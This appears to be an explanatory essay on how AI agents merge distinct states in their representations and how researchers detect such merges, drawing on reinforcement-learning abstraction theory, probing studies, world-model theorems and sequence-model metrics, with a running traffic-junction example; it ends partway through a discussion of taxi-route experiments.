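# Coarse state representations in AI agents and how to detect them

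## What it means for an agent to merge states

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Examples include the software that drives a car and a language model that edits files or books flights. The agent has some internal representation of the state it is in, and its choices can depend only on the information in that representation. The representation is coarse when it merges situations that the designers consider distinct. This is often harmless, but it does harm when the merged situations call for different actions. An agent may score well in training for a long time before it meets such a case.

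Take a driverless car coming up to a junction with traffic lights. On most days the lights settle the matter. Now and then a police officer is standing in the road directing traffic, and then the officer's signals count and the lights don't. The *Convention on Road Traffic*, a treaty that opened for signature in Vienna, puts the instructions of authorised officials above traffic lights and recommends that a raised arm should mean stop. The British rules, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, also oblige drivers to obey a police officer's signals. Leaving out amber lights and officers who wave cars through a red, the junction has four states:

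| Light | Officer signalling stop | Right action | Four-way partition | Lights-only partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | no | drive | group A | group P |
| green | yes | stop | group B | group P |
| red | no | stop | group C | group Q |
| red | yes | stop | group D | group Q |

A partition puts each state in exactly one group, and the agent treats all states in a group alike. With the four-way partition, the car can act correctly in every row. With the lights-only partition, it has one response for P and one for Q, so if it drives on green, it does so even when an officer is present. That car gets three of the four rows right, and because officers are rare, it will also act correctly at nearly every real junction.

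"State" is shorthand here. A full state includes everything about a situation that could affect what happens next or what the agent should do, so each row of the table covers countless full states that differ in weather, traffic and so on. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each true state to an abstract state, which the agent works with. The function partitions the true states into groups, with two states in the same group when φ gives the same output for both. For the lights-only car, φ(green, officer) = φ(green, no officer). The policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that the agent uses to pick its actions. If the policy receives only the output of φ, it cannot distinguish these two states, however sophisticated it is.

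One partition is coarser than another, and the other finer, if it can be formed by merging the other's groups. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls φ₁ finer than φ₂ if φ₂ merges every pair of states that φ₁ merges. The finest partition gives every state its own group, and the coarsest puts all states in one group. Some pairs of partitions can't be ranked. A car that responded only to the officer would merge green with red but separate states that differ only in the officer's signal, so its partition is neither finer nor coarser than the lights-only one.

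Merging states can be harmless. The lights-only car merges the two red states, but it should stop in both. The two green states are a case of aliasing, which *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making* (2023) defines as states that appear identical to the agent but require different actions. According to Huang (2026) in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, merging is harmless for a single decision exactly when each group of merged states has one action that is best in every case that can actually occur.

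### What the designers think the agent distinguishes

The car's designers also have a partition in mind, the assumed partition, which is the set of distinctions they believe the agent makes. They may have got it from the specification, test drives or common sense, and they may be wrong. Decision theorists face the same problem when they model people. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, points out that a model of someone's concepts can describe either the concepts the person has or the ones an observer ascribes to them, and that the literature switches between the two.

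Suppose the designers assume the four-way partition. The car's own partition could be coarser, as in the lights-only case. It could be finer, if the car also responds differently on wet and dry roads. That difference is probably welcome, but a car that obeys officers only in dry weather also has a finer partition. Or the car's partition could cut across the designers'. If the training footage always showed officers in high-visibility jackets, the car might learn to stop for the jacket. It would then merge an officer signalling stop with a road worker who is just standing there, two states the designers keep separate. It would also separate an officer in a jacket from one in a dark uniform, whom the designers treat the same. The car would still make no mistakes in a test where all the signalling officers wear these jackets and nobody else does.

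Detecting the merge requires an out-of-distribution test, which puts the agent in situations that differ in a chosen way from those in training. Here, the test would include a road worker in a jacket with arms down and an officer in a dark uniform with an arm up.

The designers' list can also leave out states. An engineer can list every state of a traffic light because it is a finite automaton, a system with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol, but nobody can list every state of a street. Dietrich's example is a planner choosing a site for a nuclear plant. The planner's concept of states is coarse if it includes "a tsunami" without specifying which direction it comes from, and non-exhaustive if it leaves out tsunamis entirely. *Expected utility theory with "small worlds"* (Gyntelberg and Hansen, 2004) quotes a 1954 passage in which the statistician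 Leonard Savage made the same distinction. He wrote that a smaller world comes from "neglecting some distinctions between states", not from ignoring states.

For a trained network, failing to anticipate a state is mostly the same as merging it with others. The network returns some action for every input, so a state that nobody thought of falls into an existing group and gets that group's usual action. If that action is wrong for the state, the state is an unmodelled contingency. An example is a passer-by stepping out to stop traffic after a crash, if the car groups the scene with "green, no officer" and drives on.

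### Why agents merge states at all

Few human drivers could say what colour the parked cars were on the last street, and they drive no worse for it. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) argues that a world model, an internal representation from which an agent could predict the results of its actions, should likewise keep what its job requires and discard what gets in the way. Preserving more information does not in itself make the representation better.

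Agents built on language models normally receive the full history of their observations and actions at every step. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this history can be removed. They searched for short programs that keep a running summary, and gave the same model only the summary. In two simulated environments the average input shrank by up to 71% and 57%. The success rate rose by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3, so they detected no systematic difference. This result covers only one fixed model on those tasks. Huang stresses that whether a representation is adequate depends on the task and on which situations occur. If the driver's job is to find a stolen blue car, the representation needs to include the colour of parked cars. For any agent, it is therefore useful to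 ask which distinctions it has lost and whether its designers know.

Training largely determines which states an agent merges. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with high reward become more likely. This encourages the agent to distinguish two states only where doing so changes the reward. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) hypothesizes that a network trained this way may come to represent two states alike simply because they share a best action, as the two red states at the junction do.

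Language models are first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. This training supports distinctions that help with prediction, which need not be the ones that matter for acting. Kim states a formal proposition that a representation can be good enough to predict future observations and still lack a distinction on which the best action depends.

An agent can score well even if it has lost the distinction between states. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot policy trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with them. The scene nearly always showed which task to perform. The version trained with instructions may still use them, but its score is little evidence that it does.

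### Four places where a distinction can fail

When the car drives past the officer's raised arm, the difference between arm up and arm down has got lost somewhere between the street and the wheels. There are four places where this can happen:

1. Not in the input. A lorry hides the officer from the cameras, or the software behind the cameras passes on a list of vehicles and lights with no entry for gestures.
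2. Not encoded. The arm is there in the camera image, but the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute from the image, come out the same whether the arm is up or down.
3. Not used. The activations differ, but the choice of action does not depend on the difference.
4. Outweighed. The raised arm does push the policy towards braking, and the green light pushes harder towards driving on.

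All four cases look the same to someone watching from the pavement, so the wrong action alone isn't enough to diagnose the cause. The cause matters because each case needs a different repair. A better camera, for example, won't fix a policy that gives more weight to the traffic light than to the officer.

An agent's input merges two states if no person or program could tell them apart from exactly the data the agent received. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator that contains no ambulances or fire engines. Real streets with and without an ambulance then look the same to the agent, and no amount of practice in the simulator can teach it to pull over. The paper defines a blind spot as a state in the agent's representation where the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the corresponding real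 states. Testers can prove a blind spot with one bad outcome but cannot rule one out with any number of good ones, because some real state in the same group may not have come up yet. In language-model agents, the place to look for merged states is the harness, the software around the model that controls what it receives, what it remembers and which tools it can use. The model cannot act on information that the harness drops from the history, and Chittepu's programs drop some on purpose.

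Changing the input is sometimes enough to show where detail is lost. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text, on questions about small objects in large pictures. The model got 59.2% right with a tight limit on the size of the image representation and 82.7% with a looser one. The questions and the model were the same, so the detail must have been lost early, at the input or in the encoding.

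The standard tool for testing whether a network encodes a fact about the state is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read the fact from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the fact is encoded, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is absent, because the activations may hold it in a form too complicated for a small classifier. *FactoryBench* (2026) used a probe to diagnose wrong answers about industrial machines. The probe detected whether a fault was present from the activations of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with an accuracy of 0.83. The model's own answers were unreliable and leaned towards reporting faults, even though its activations encoded whether there was one.

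Encoding police gestures may well be the hard part. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) notes that a recogniser has to work from continuous road video, using only past frames, while the officer's arms pass through in-between poses. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested the vision-language models of the time on traffic gestures in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* and found none accurate and robust enough to trust.

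A probe's result also depends on which part of the model it reads. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) placed probes on the image-processing part of six vision-language models. The probes' accuracy at telling altered images from unaltered ones was 0.66 to 0.71 higher than the rate at which the models' answers changed. Much of this gap would remain even if the probes guessed at random, because random guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced two-way choice. A distinction present in the image part can also be lost on the way to the language part. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), discussing models that fail to locate objects, leaves open whether the connection between the parts loses the information or the language part receives it but fails to use it.

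A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model never uses, such as what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as leftovers from earlier processing. To test whether the model uses the information, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends an intervention in which researchers remove or change the information in the activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this with a probe for truthful and deceptive answers. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

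Telling "not used" from "outweighed" is harder. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, gave robot policies a familiar scene and an instruction that named a different object in it. Scene and task had been paired in training, so this is the kind of out-of-distribution test that would expose the jacket car. Across four policies in simulation, the robots went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Probes on two of the policies nevertheless identified the newly named object almost perfectly, which rules out "not encoded" for those two. The new instruction also shifted the policies' intermediate action predictions, so it had some effect, but nobody showed that the shift was towards the right object, so the new instruction could have been either not used or outweighed.

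Ding and colleagues found a similar split without examining the network's internals. They gave a model a picture of a pig with an altered number of legs. When they asked it to draw a box around each leg, the number of boxes matched the altered number, but when they asked how many legs there were, it gave the same answer as for an ordinary pig. Across all such pictures, the boxes matched the true count 28.6% of the time, and the answers were right 4.2% of the time. So most of the errors began with perception, but many did not.

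Switching the traffic light off at the junction and comparing arm up with arm down would settle the question. If the car now brakes only for the raised arm, the policy was able to use the arm, and the green light had been overriding it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test with pictures such as a blue banana, which some models call yellow. Probes recovered the colour about equally well whether the model went on to answer correctly or not. Success across models tracked the margin between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" at the last layer. When the activations for the blue banana were replaced with those for a yellow one, 60% to 84% of outputs changed from the colour in the picture to the usual colour, so the models do use the colour. It is reasonable to infer from the layer-by-layer scores that the usual colour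 outweighs the pictured one when models answer wrongly, but the swap only tested changing right answers to wrong ones, not the reverse.

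## Theory: what an agent can ignore without losing reward

Whether a merge does harm depends on the task, and reinforcement-learning theory makes this dependence exact. It describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, build one from five parts:

- S, a finite set of states
- A, a set of actions
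- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count (at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size)

"Markov" means that the current state and action fix the odds of what comes next, so the earlier history adds nothing.

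The optimal policy, π*, is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows π* from then on:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all next actions a′. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q*.

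The junction needs some rewards. Let driving on a clear green be worth +1, driving against an officer −50, and stopping 0. Running a red light with no officer there can cost 10. Suppose also that the next junction is a random draw, whatever the car does at this one. The future then adds the same amount to every option, and only the immediate reward matters:

| State | Drive | Stop | Best action |
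|---|---|---|---|
| green, no officer | +1 | 0 | drive |
| green, officer | −50 | 0 | stop |
| red, no officer | −10 | 0 | stop |
| red, officer | −50 | 0 | stop |

### Which merges are safe

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted state abstractions into five kinds by what merged states must have in common. The finest kind preserves the dynamics and the rewards. It may merge states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every group G,

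R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s₁, a, s′) = Σ T(s₂, a, s′), with both sums over the states s′ in G.

Two states in the same group must have the same rewards and the same chance of leading to each group. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives "bisimulation" as another name for this condition. The Myhill-Nerode theorem gives a similar condition for merging states in finite automata.

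A Q* abstraction is coarser. It may merge two states if every action has the same optimal value in both:

Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every a.

The coarsest kind, a π* abstraction, preserves only the best action:

π*(s₁) = π*(s₂).

At the junction, the two states with an officer have identical rewards, so even the finest kind of abstraction may merge them. That leaves three groups, the same three that a Q* abstraction needs. A π* abstraction needs only two, "green, no officer" and everything else, and a car that uses it earns as much reward as one with the four-way partition. The lights-only partition also has two groups, but it fails all three conditions because it merges the two green states. So you can't reliably tell from the number of groups whether an agent has lost anything important.

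An abstraction that preserves the dynamics must separate states that lead to different groups, even if Q* is the same in both. Suppose that on some days roadworks send all traffic beyond the junction down Mill Lane instead of the High Street. The two streets are equally good for the trip, but Mill Lane has a school, and the penalty for speeding is larger there. The optimal policy never speeds, so Q* at the green light is the same on both kinds of day, and a Q* abstraction can merge the two green-light states. But the streets themselves belong in different groups, because their rewards for speeding differ. Driving on from the green light therefore leads to a different group on each kind of day, so an abstraction that preserves the dynamics can't merge those states.

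Suppose the passenger now asks to stop at a chemist's on the High Street. A car that has kept the dynamics can work out whether driving on will take it there, and replan if it won't. A car with the Q* abstraction stores how good each option was for the old trip, but not where it leads. It can still rank the options, which helps if an ambulance comes up behind and the car has to move. Creeping through an empty red light reduces reward by 10, while driving at an officer reduces it by 50. A car that has kept only the best action stores "stop" for both cases and cannot choose between them.

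*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung) uses this hierarchy to probe language models and gives a more everyday example. A record of how many objects each box holds is enough for counting them, but not for predicting what the boxes will contain after somebody moves the key. Even the finest of these abstractions, which preserves the dynamics, may drop a detail that affected neither the dynamics nor the old rewards, such as the colour of the stolen car.

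An abstraction can also allow the optimal policy but stop the agent from finding it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates a theorem about agents that plan using only the merged states. Four of the five kinds of abstraction guarantee a policy that is optimal in the full MDP, but the π* abstraction does not. For example, suppose a car at a fork can go left onto a free road or right onto a toll road, and the best action on either road is to drive on. A π* abstraction may merge the two roads because they share the same best action. Left and right then lead to the same merged state, so the planner may choose the toll road. The next finer kind of abstraction in the hierarchy prevents this by also preserving the value of the best action. The remaining kind preserves the action values of every policy, and comes between Q* and the kind that preserves the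 dynamics.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, adjusts its estimates of Q* after each step. It reaches an optimal policy with a Q* abstraction but, like planning, can settle on a worse one with a π* abstraction. Walsh and colleagues illustrate the planning problem with a grid world whose states consist of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. The Q* abstraction keeps X, Y and the colour. The π* abstraction keeps only X because the best action depends on X alone, but a planner given only X computes a suboptimal policy.

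One hypothesis mentioned earlier is that training on reward pushes networks to represent states alike when they share a best action. If so, an agent may act correctly in the merged states but choose badly when deciding which of those states to enter.

Merging states can also make a Markov process non-Markov, so that the next state depends on the past as well as the current state. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which actions a and b lead from a first state to two different states, which the abstraction merges. From the merged state, action a always leads to a certain third state if the previous action was a, and never does if it was b. An agent that sees only the merged state can't predict its next step unless it remembers its last action. Memory can thus restore a distinction that the current input lacks, and a test that shows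 the agent single snapshots would miss this.

### The price of ignoring the officer

The lights-only car has one group for both green states, so the reward for driving in that group has to be an average. Abel and colleagues allow any weights that add up to one within a group. For average earnings, the right weights are how often each state occurs. If an officer is signalling stop at a share p of green lights, "go on green" earns, per green light,

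(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−50) = 1 − 51p.

A car that also takes account of the officer drives when the junction is clear and stops when it isn't. It earns

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

The difference, 50p, is the price of the merge.

| Share of greens with an officer (p) | "Go on green" | Also obeys the officer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.9949 | 0.9999 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
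| 1% | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 1/51 (about 2%) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5% | −1.55 | 0.95 | 2.5 |

If training includes no officers, the loss is exactly zero. The two cars then get the same score on every green light, so reward doesn't favor learning the distinction. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because it is never applied during training.

An agent that ignores the distinction can earn more reward than one that tracks it. A car that looks out for officers will sometimes mistake a postman for an officer. If it stops needlessly at a share f of clear greens, it earns (1 − p)(1 − f) on average, which beats "go on green" only when f is below 50p/(1 − p). With an officer at one green light in 10,000, it earns less than "go on green" once it stops needlessly at more than about 0.5% of clear greens. In training without officers, it earns less if it makes any needless stops.

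When p is above 1/51, just under 2%, "go on green" has a negative average reward, and a lights-only car does better by always stopping. Its designers would soon notice that it never crosses a junction. Values of p below 1/51 are more dangerous, because ignoring officers still gives a positive average reward and the car looks normal. At one officer per 1,000 green lights, the lights-only car scores 0.949 and the better car 0.999, and a test drive past 1,000 green lights has a 37% chance of including no officer.

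### Merging states that are nearly alike

Real states are seldom exactly alike, so Abel and colleagues allow a margin ε. Their approximate Q* abstraction may merge two states if, for every action, their Q* values differ by no more than ε. The agent then plans with the merged states and uses the resulting policy in the full MDP. From any starting state, that policy falls short of the optimum by at most

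2ε / (1 − γ)².

The paper scales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, but the bound scales with the rewards, so the junction's numbers can be used in it without rescaling.

Suppose driving on green is worth 1 on a dry road and 0.9 on a wet one, and the car merges the two. If only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0), the loss is at most 0.2. If later rewards count too, ε is the difference in Q* between the merged states. At γ = 0.9, the same ε of 0.1 gives a loss of at most 20, because errors in the values can lead to worse actions at every later step. The bound is looser still if the merged states have similar rewards and transitions instead of similar Q*. In scaled rewards, it is 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of states. With four states and γ = 0.9, this is 37 times the Q* bound for the same ε.

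For the two green states at the junction, ε is 51, the gap between +1 and −50. Even at γ = 0, the bound is 102, twice the whole range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing. The bound covers every state separately, so it stays this large however rare officers are, but a rare state hardly affects an average score.

Merging states with a large ε can lose reward, but it doesn't always. The values of driving in the two red states differ by 40, which gives a useless bound of 80, yet merging the states loses no reward because the car should stop in both. A more serious limitation for designers is that they need the true Q* of both states to work out ε, so they can't use the bound to find a distinction that isn't already on their list.

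### Doing well under changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned to do well under many conditions, like a car that has to drive well whatever the share of officers, rather than in a single town. They describe the environment as a causal network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and each variable's probabilities given its causes. Conditions change through shifts, each of which resets or alters one variable regardless of the others. Shifts can also be mixed, as when a police chief posts officers at a random 1% of junctions. The agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best policy's under the same conditions.

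Their first theorem concerns an agent with zero regret under every mixture of such shifts. In almost all environments, its policies are enough to reconstruct the causal network over all the variables that affect the reward. With a small regret δ, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for all the shifts.

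An agent's behaviour can reveal such knowledge, as the junction example shows. Suppose a car sees only the lights but always drives optimally for the conditions, and an observer wants to find p, the usual share of green lights with an officer. The observer posts extra officers at a random share q of green lights and tells the car q. The total share is now q + (1 − q)p. As q rises, the car stops driving on green when the total reaches 1/51. If this happens at q = 1%, p must be about 0.97%. The observer only needs to know the rewards and see whether the car goes or stops. Richens and Everitt base their proof on the same idea, a search for the mixtures at which the optimal action changes.

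The car in this example still doesn't see the officer. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy available from the same inputs, so a car that sees only the lights can meet its condition. To do so, the car must learn how common officers are. A car that goes on green everywhere fails the condition, because where an officer stands at every junction, it loses 50 per green light compared with a car that stops.

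The proof makes demanding assumptions. The observer needs the agent's policy for each of a very large set of shifts, so the agent has to know or detect which shift has happened. The proof also covers only single decisions that do not affect the environment, so it fits a car choosing whether to stop at one junction, but not a journey in which each turn determines what the car meets next.

### Doing well at many goals

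*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; the conference version is titled *General agents need world models*) studies journeys of that kind. It keeps the conditions fixed and varies the goals. The environment is an MDP without a reward function, with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state and chooses its actions deterministically.

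A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach state s and take action a there" or "be in state s′ at the next step", or several such sequences joined by "or". Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem requires that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, for example, the agent must succeed at least half as often as an optimal agent.

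The proof is a recipe for extracting a transition probability from the agent's choices. Take one transition at the junction: the car waits at a clear green, and at the next step an officer is standing in the road. Suppose that the true probability is 10%, and that an experimenter wants to find this out. The experimenter gives the car a goal with two alternatives:

- Wait first. Then return to a clear green and wait there, 100 times in all, with an officer stepping out at most k times.
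- Drive on first. Then do the same, with an officer stepping out more than k times.

The car's first action shows which alternative it has picked. When k is 0, a perfect car chooses "more than k". The experimenter raises k until the choice flips, which happens at the median number of appearances, here k = 10. Dividing 10 by the 100 trials gives 10%. Repeating this procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

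Less competent agents give away almost as much. With δ = 0.5, the inequalities in the proof allow the flip to come only at k = 9, 10 or 11, so the estimate is still between 9% and 11%. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, the theorem's general bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The 100 trials make a goal of depth 201, and the bound in this example is 0.042. For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks as n grows. An agent that satisfies the condition on very long goals must therefore encode accurate transition probabilities, even if it often fails at those goals.

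Rare events are the exception. If an officer steps out in only one case in 1,000, the bound at the same depth and δ is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. Even a perfect car would bet on "no officers at all" until the number of trials reached 693, which takes a goal of depth 1,387. With fewer trials, this procedure returns zero whether officers are rare or impossible. The transitions that matter at the junction are the unlikely ones, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, an imperfect agent or one with a limited horizon may never have to learn some unlikely transitions.

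They also tried a simpler version of the recipe on simulated agents, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals up to depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 200, and it did not fall further up to depth 600. With 500 steps, it stayed above 0.15 at every depth. The error that remains at great depth probably comes from what the agents had not learned about the environment, so a better extraction method would not remove it.

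The recipe worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition. This is encouraging, because no real agent is likely to meet that condition for every goal. But each simulated agent had learned an explicit model of the transitions from experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's choices can reveal a model that is known to be there, but not whether the recipe works as well on a network trained without one.

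The 2025 proof also relies on huge goals. For 100 trials, the two alternatives together list all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of successes and failures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) improves the proof to need only goals of width 2, where width is the number of different sub-goals in the main goal. The theorem therefore also covers less general agents. The same paper extends the result to partially observed environments, which the 2025 proof left out. Without that extension, the theorem would not apply to a car when a lorry can block its view of the officer.

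### Narrow and broad competence

The lights-only car is consistent with these theorems, which concern agents that do well under many conditions or at many goals. The car does well at one task, with one reward and no officers. Given the goal "wait until an officer steps out, then drive on", it would fail because it can't tell when an officer has stepped out. The theorems therefore imply nothing about what it has learned.

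A second theorem from Richens and colleagues covers agents whose goals all fall due at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for every one of these goals, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action makes the target most likely. If all actions are equally good, every policy is optimal and the agent's choices contain no information about those probabilities.

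Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose officers and traffic jams tend to occur together. To reach its goals, a car may only need to predict the two jointly from one moment to the next, without knowing whether officers cause jams or jams bring out officers. It would need to know which if the city withdrew its officers, because the jams would disappear in the first case and get worse in the second.

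The first difficulty with real agents is that somebody has to write down the list of states, S. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) agrees with Kim that what a world model must capture depends on its purpose. In the theorem, that purpose is every goal that can be stated in terms of the states in S. If the designers leave officers out of S, a car can be competent at all of these goals and encode every transition between the listed states, but the theorem still guarantees nothing about officers. The theorem takes the designers' partition as given, so it cannot test whether that partition is right.

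The streets also violate the theorem's other assumptions. A wrecked car cannot get back to the junction, so not every state is reachable from every other, and traffic patterns change from year to year. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses what its policy encodes. A car might pass every test about officers when its goals mention them, but still follow the traffic lights instead of the officer when its goal is to get home. The distinction would then have failed at one of the last two of the four possible places, "not used" or "outweighed".

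Someone looking for merged states usually wants to know how the agent represents the world, rather than how the world is. Richens and colleagues show that the same recipe can provide this if we instead assume that the agent has its own model and acts nearly optimally according to it. The extracted probabilities are then the agent's, whether or not they are accurate. A car whose model contains no officers would bet on "at most k" from k = 0 onwards, even at a junction where an officer steps out every other minute.

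## Behavioural tests where the true state is known

An agent's choices between goals can reveal what its world model contains, but many networks pursue no goals and only continue sequences, such as the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi ride. A tester who knows the rules behind the sequences can work out which state each history leads to, then check whether the network treats two histories alike if and only if they lead to the same state.

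### Telling states apart by what can follow

Take a car park with three spaces, which starts the day empty. Its barrier records "in" when a car enters and "out" when one leaves. The car park is a finite automaton with four states, one for each possible number of cars inside:

| Cars inside | Valid next symbols | Is "in, in" valid? | Is "out, out" valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | yes | no |
| 1 | in, out | yes | no |
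| 2 | in, out | no | yes |
| 3 | out | no | yes |

The histories "in" and "in, out, in" both leave one car inside, so the same sequences can follow both. The history "in, in" leaves two cars. The next symbol can be "in" or "out" with either one car or two inside, so telling these states apart takes two steps. Two more cars can enter if one is inside, but not if two are.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem generalises this. In the smallest automaton that fits the rules, two histories lead to the same state if and only if the same continuations are valid after both. Any two different states therefore have at least one continuation that is valid from only one of them, though it may be long. In a car park with 100 spaces, distinguishing 50 cars from 51 takes 50 arrivals in a row.

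Researchers often test sequence models one step at a time, by checking whether the model's most likely next symbol is valid. In the car park, a model can get a perfect score on this test without counting cars. Suppose it always gives the higher probability to "out" after an arrival, and to "in" after a departure or at the start of the day. Its most likely symbol is always valid, because there is always a car that can leave after an arrival and a free space after a departure. But the model uses only the last symbol, so it merges the one-car and two-car states.

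A stricter test would check every symbol to which the model gives a non-negligible probability, after every possible history. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with a perfect score on this test generates exactly the sequences that the rules allow. A nearly perfect score guarantees much less. The paper describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A model that picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board.

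### Comparing whole continuations

Vafa and colleagues therefore built two metrics that test more than one step ahead. In both, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above a threshold, normally 1%.

The compression metric uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The tester samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise.

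The distinction metric uses pairs of histories that lead to different states. The tester uses the rules to work out the boundary between the two states, which is the set of continuations that are valid after the first state and become invalid after the second only at their last step. For example, "in, in" is on the boundary between one car and two. Recall is the share of the boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Among all the continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second, precision is the share that really separate the states.

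If the model that only looks at the last symbol gives its less favoured symbol a probability above 1%, it accepts everything at a 1% threshold, so it scores 1 on compression and 0 on recall. Low recall is the warning sign of coarse states. A model that treated every history as unique would fail on compression, because it would split what should be a single state.

### Taxis, Othello and seating plans

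The main experiment trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions from one intersection to the next, so the state consists of the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

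Vafa and colleagues also forced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's direction with a random legal one. A route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Next direction legal | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of steps | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
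| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

All three models passed the one-step test. One trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it had never seen together. A probe could read the current intersection from each model's activations in more than 90% of cases. But the two models trained on shortest routes scored poorly on both metrics, and their performance collapsed after a few detours.

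In the 1% column, each step has a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest routes average about 40 tokens, so only about a third of trips are affected. The share of valid routes fell by nearly that much, which suggests that the model almost never recovered from even one detour. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa as attributing the fall to closing 1% of the streets, but in the experiment all the streets stayed open and the taxi took a different turn at 1% of steps. The article also reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the model trained on random walks still completed 97% of its routes with a detour at half of all steps.

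That model separates nearly every pair of states, so a coarse partition does not explain its failures. In half of the compression tests, it accepted a continuation after one history but rejected the same continuation after another history that led to the same corner with the same destination. Its compression score was 100% when continuations were one step long.

MIT attributes the advantage of random data to its variety, since random players make bad moves that champions never would. The random walks also contained about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest routes. But quantity alone probably doesn't explain the advantage, because the routes with traffic contained 14 times as many tokens as the shortest routes and gave no better results.

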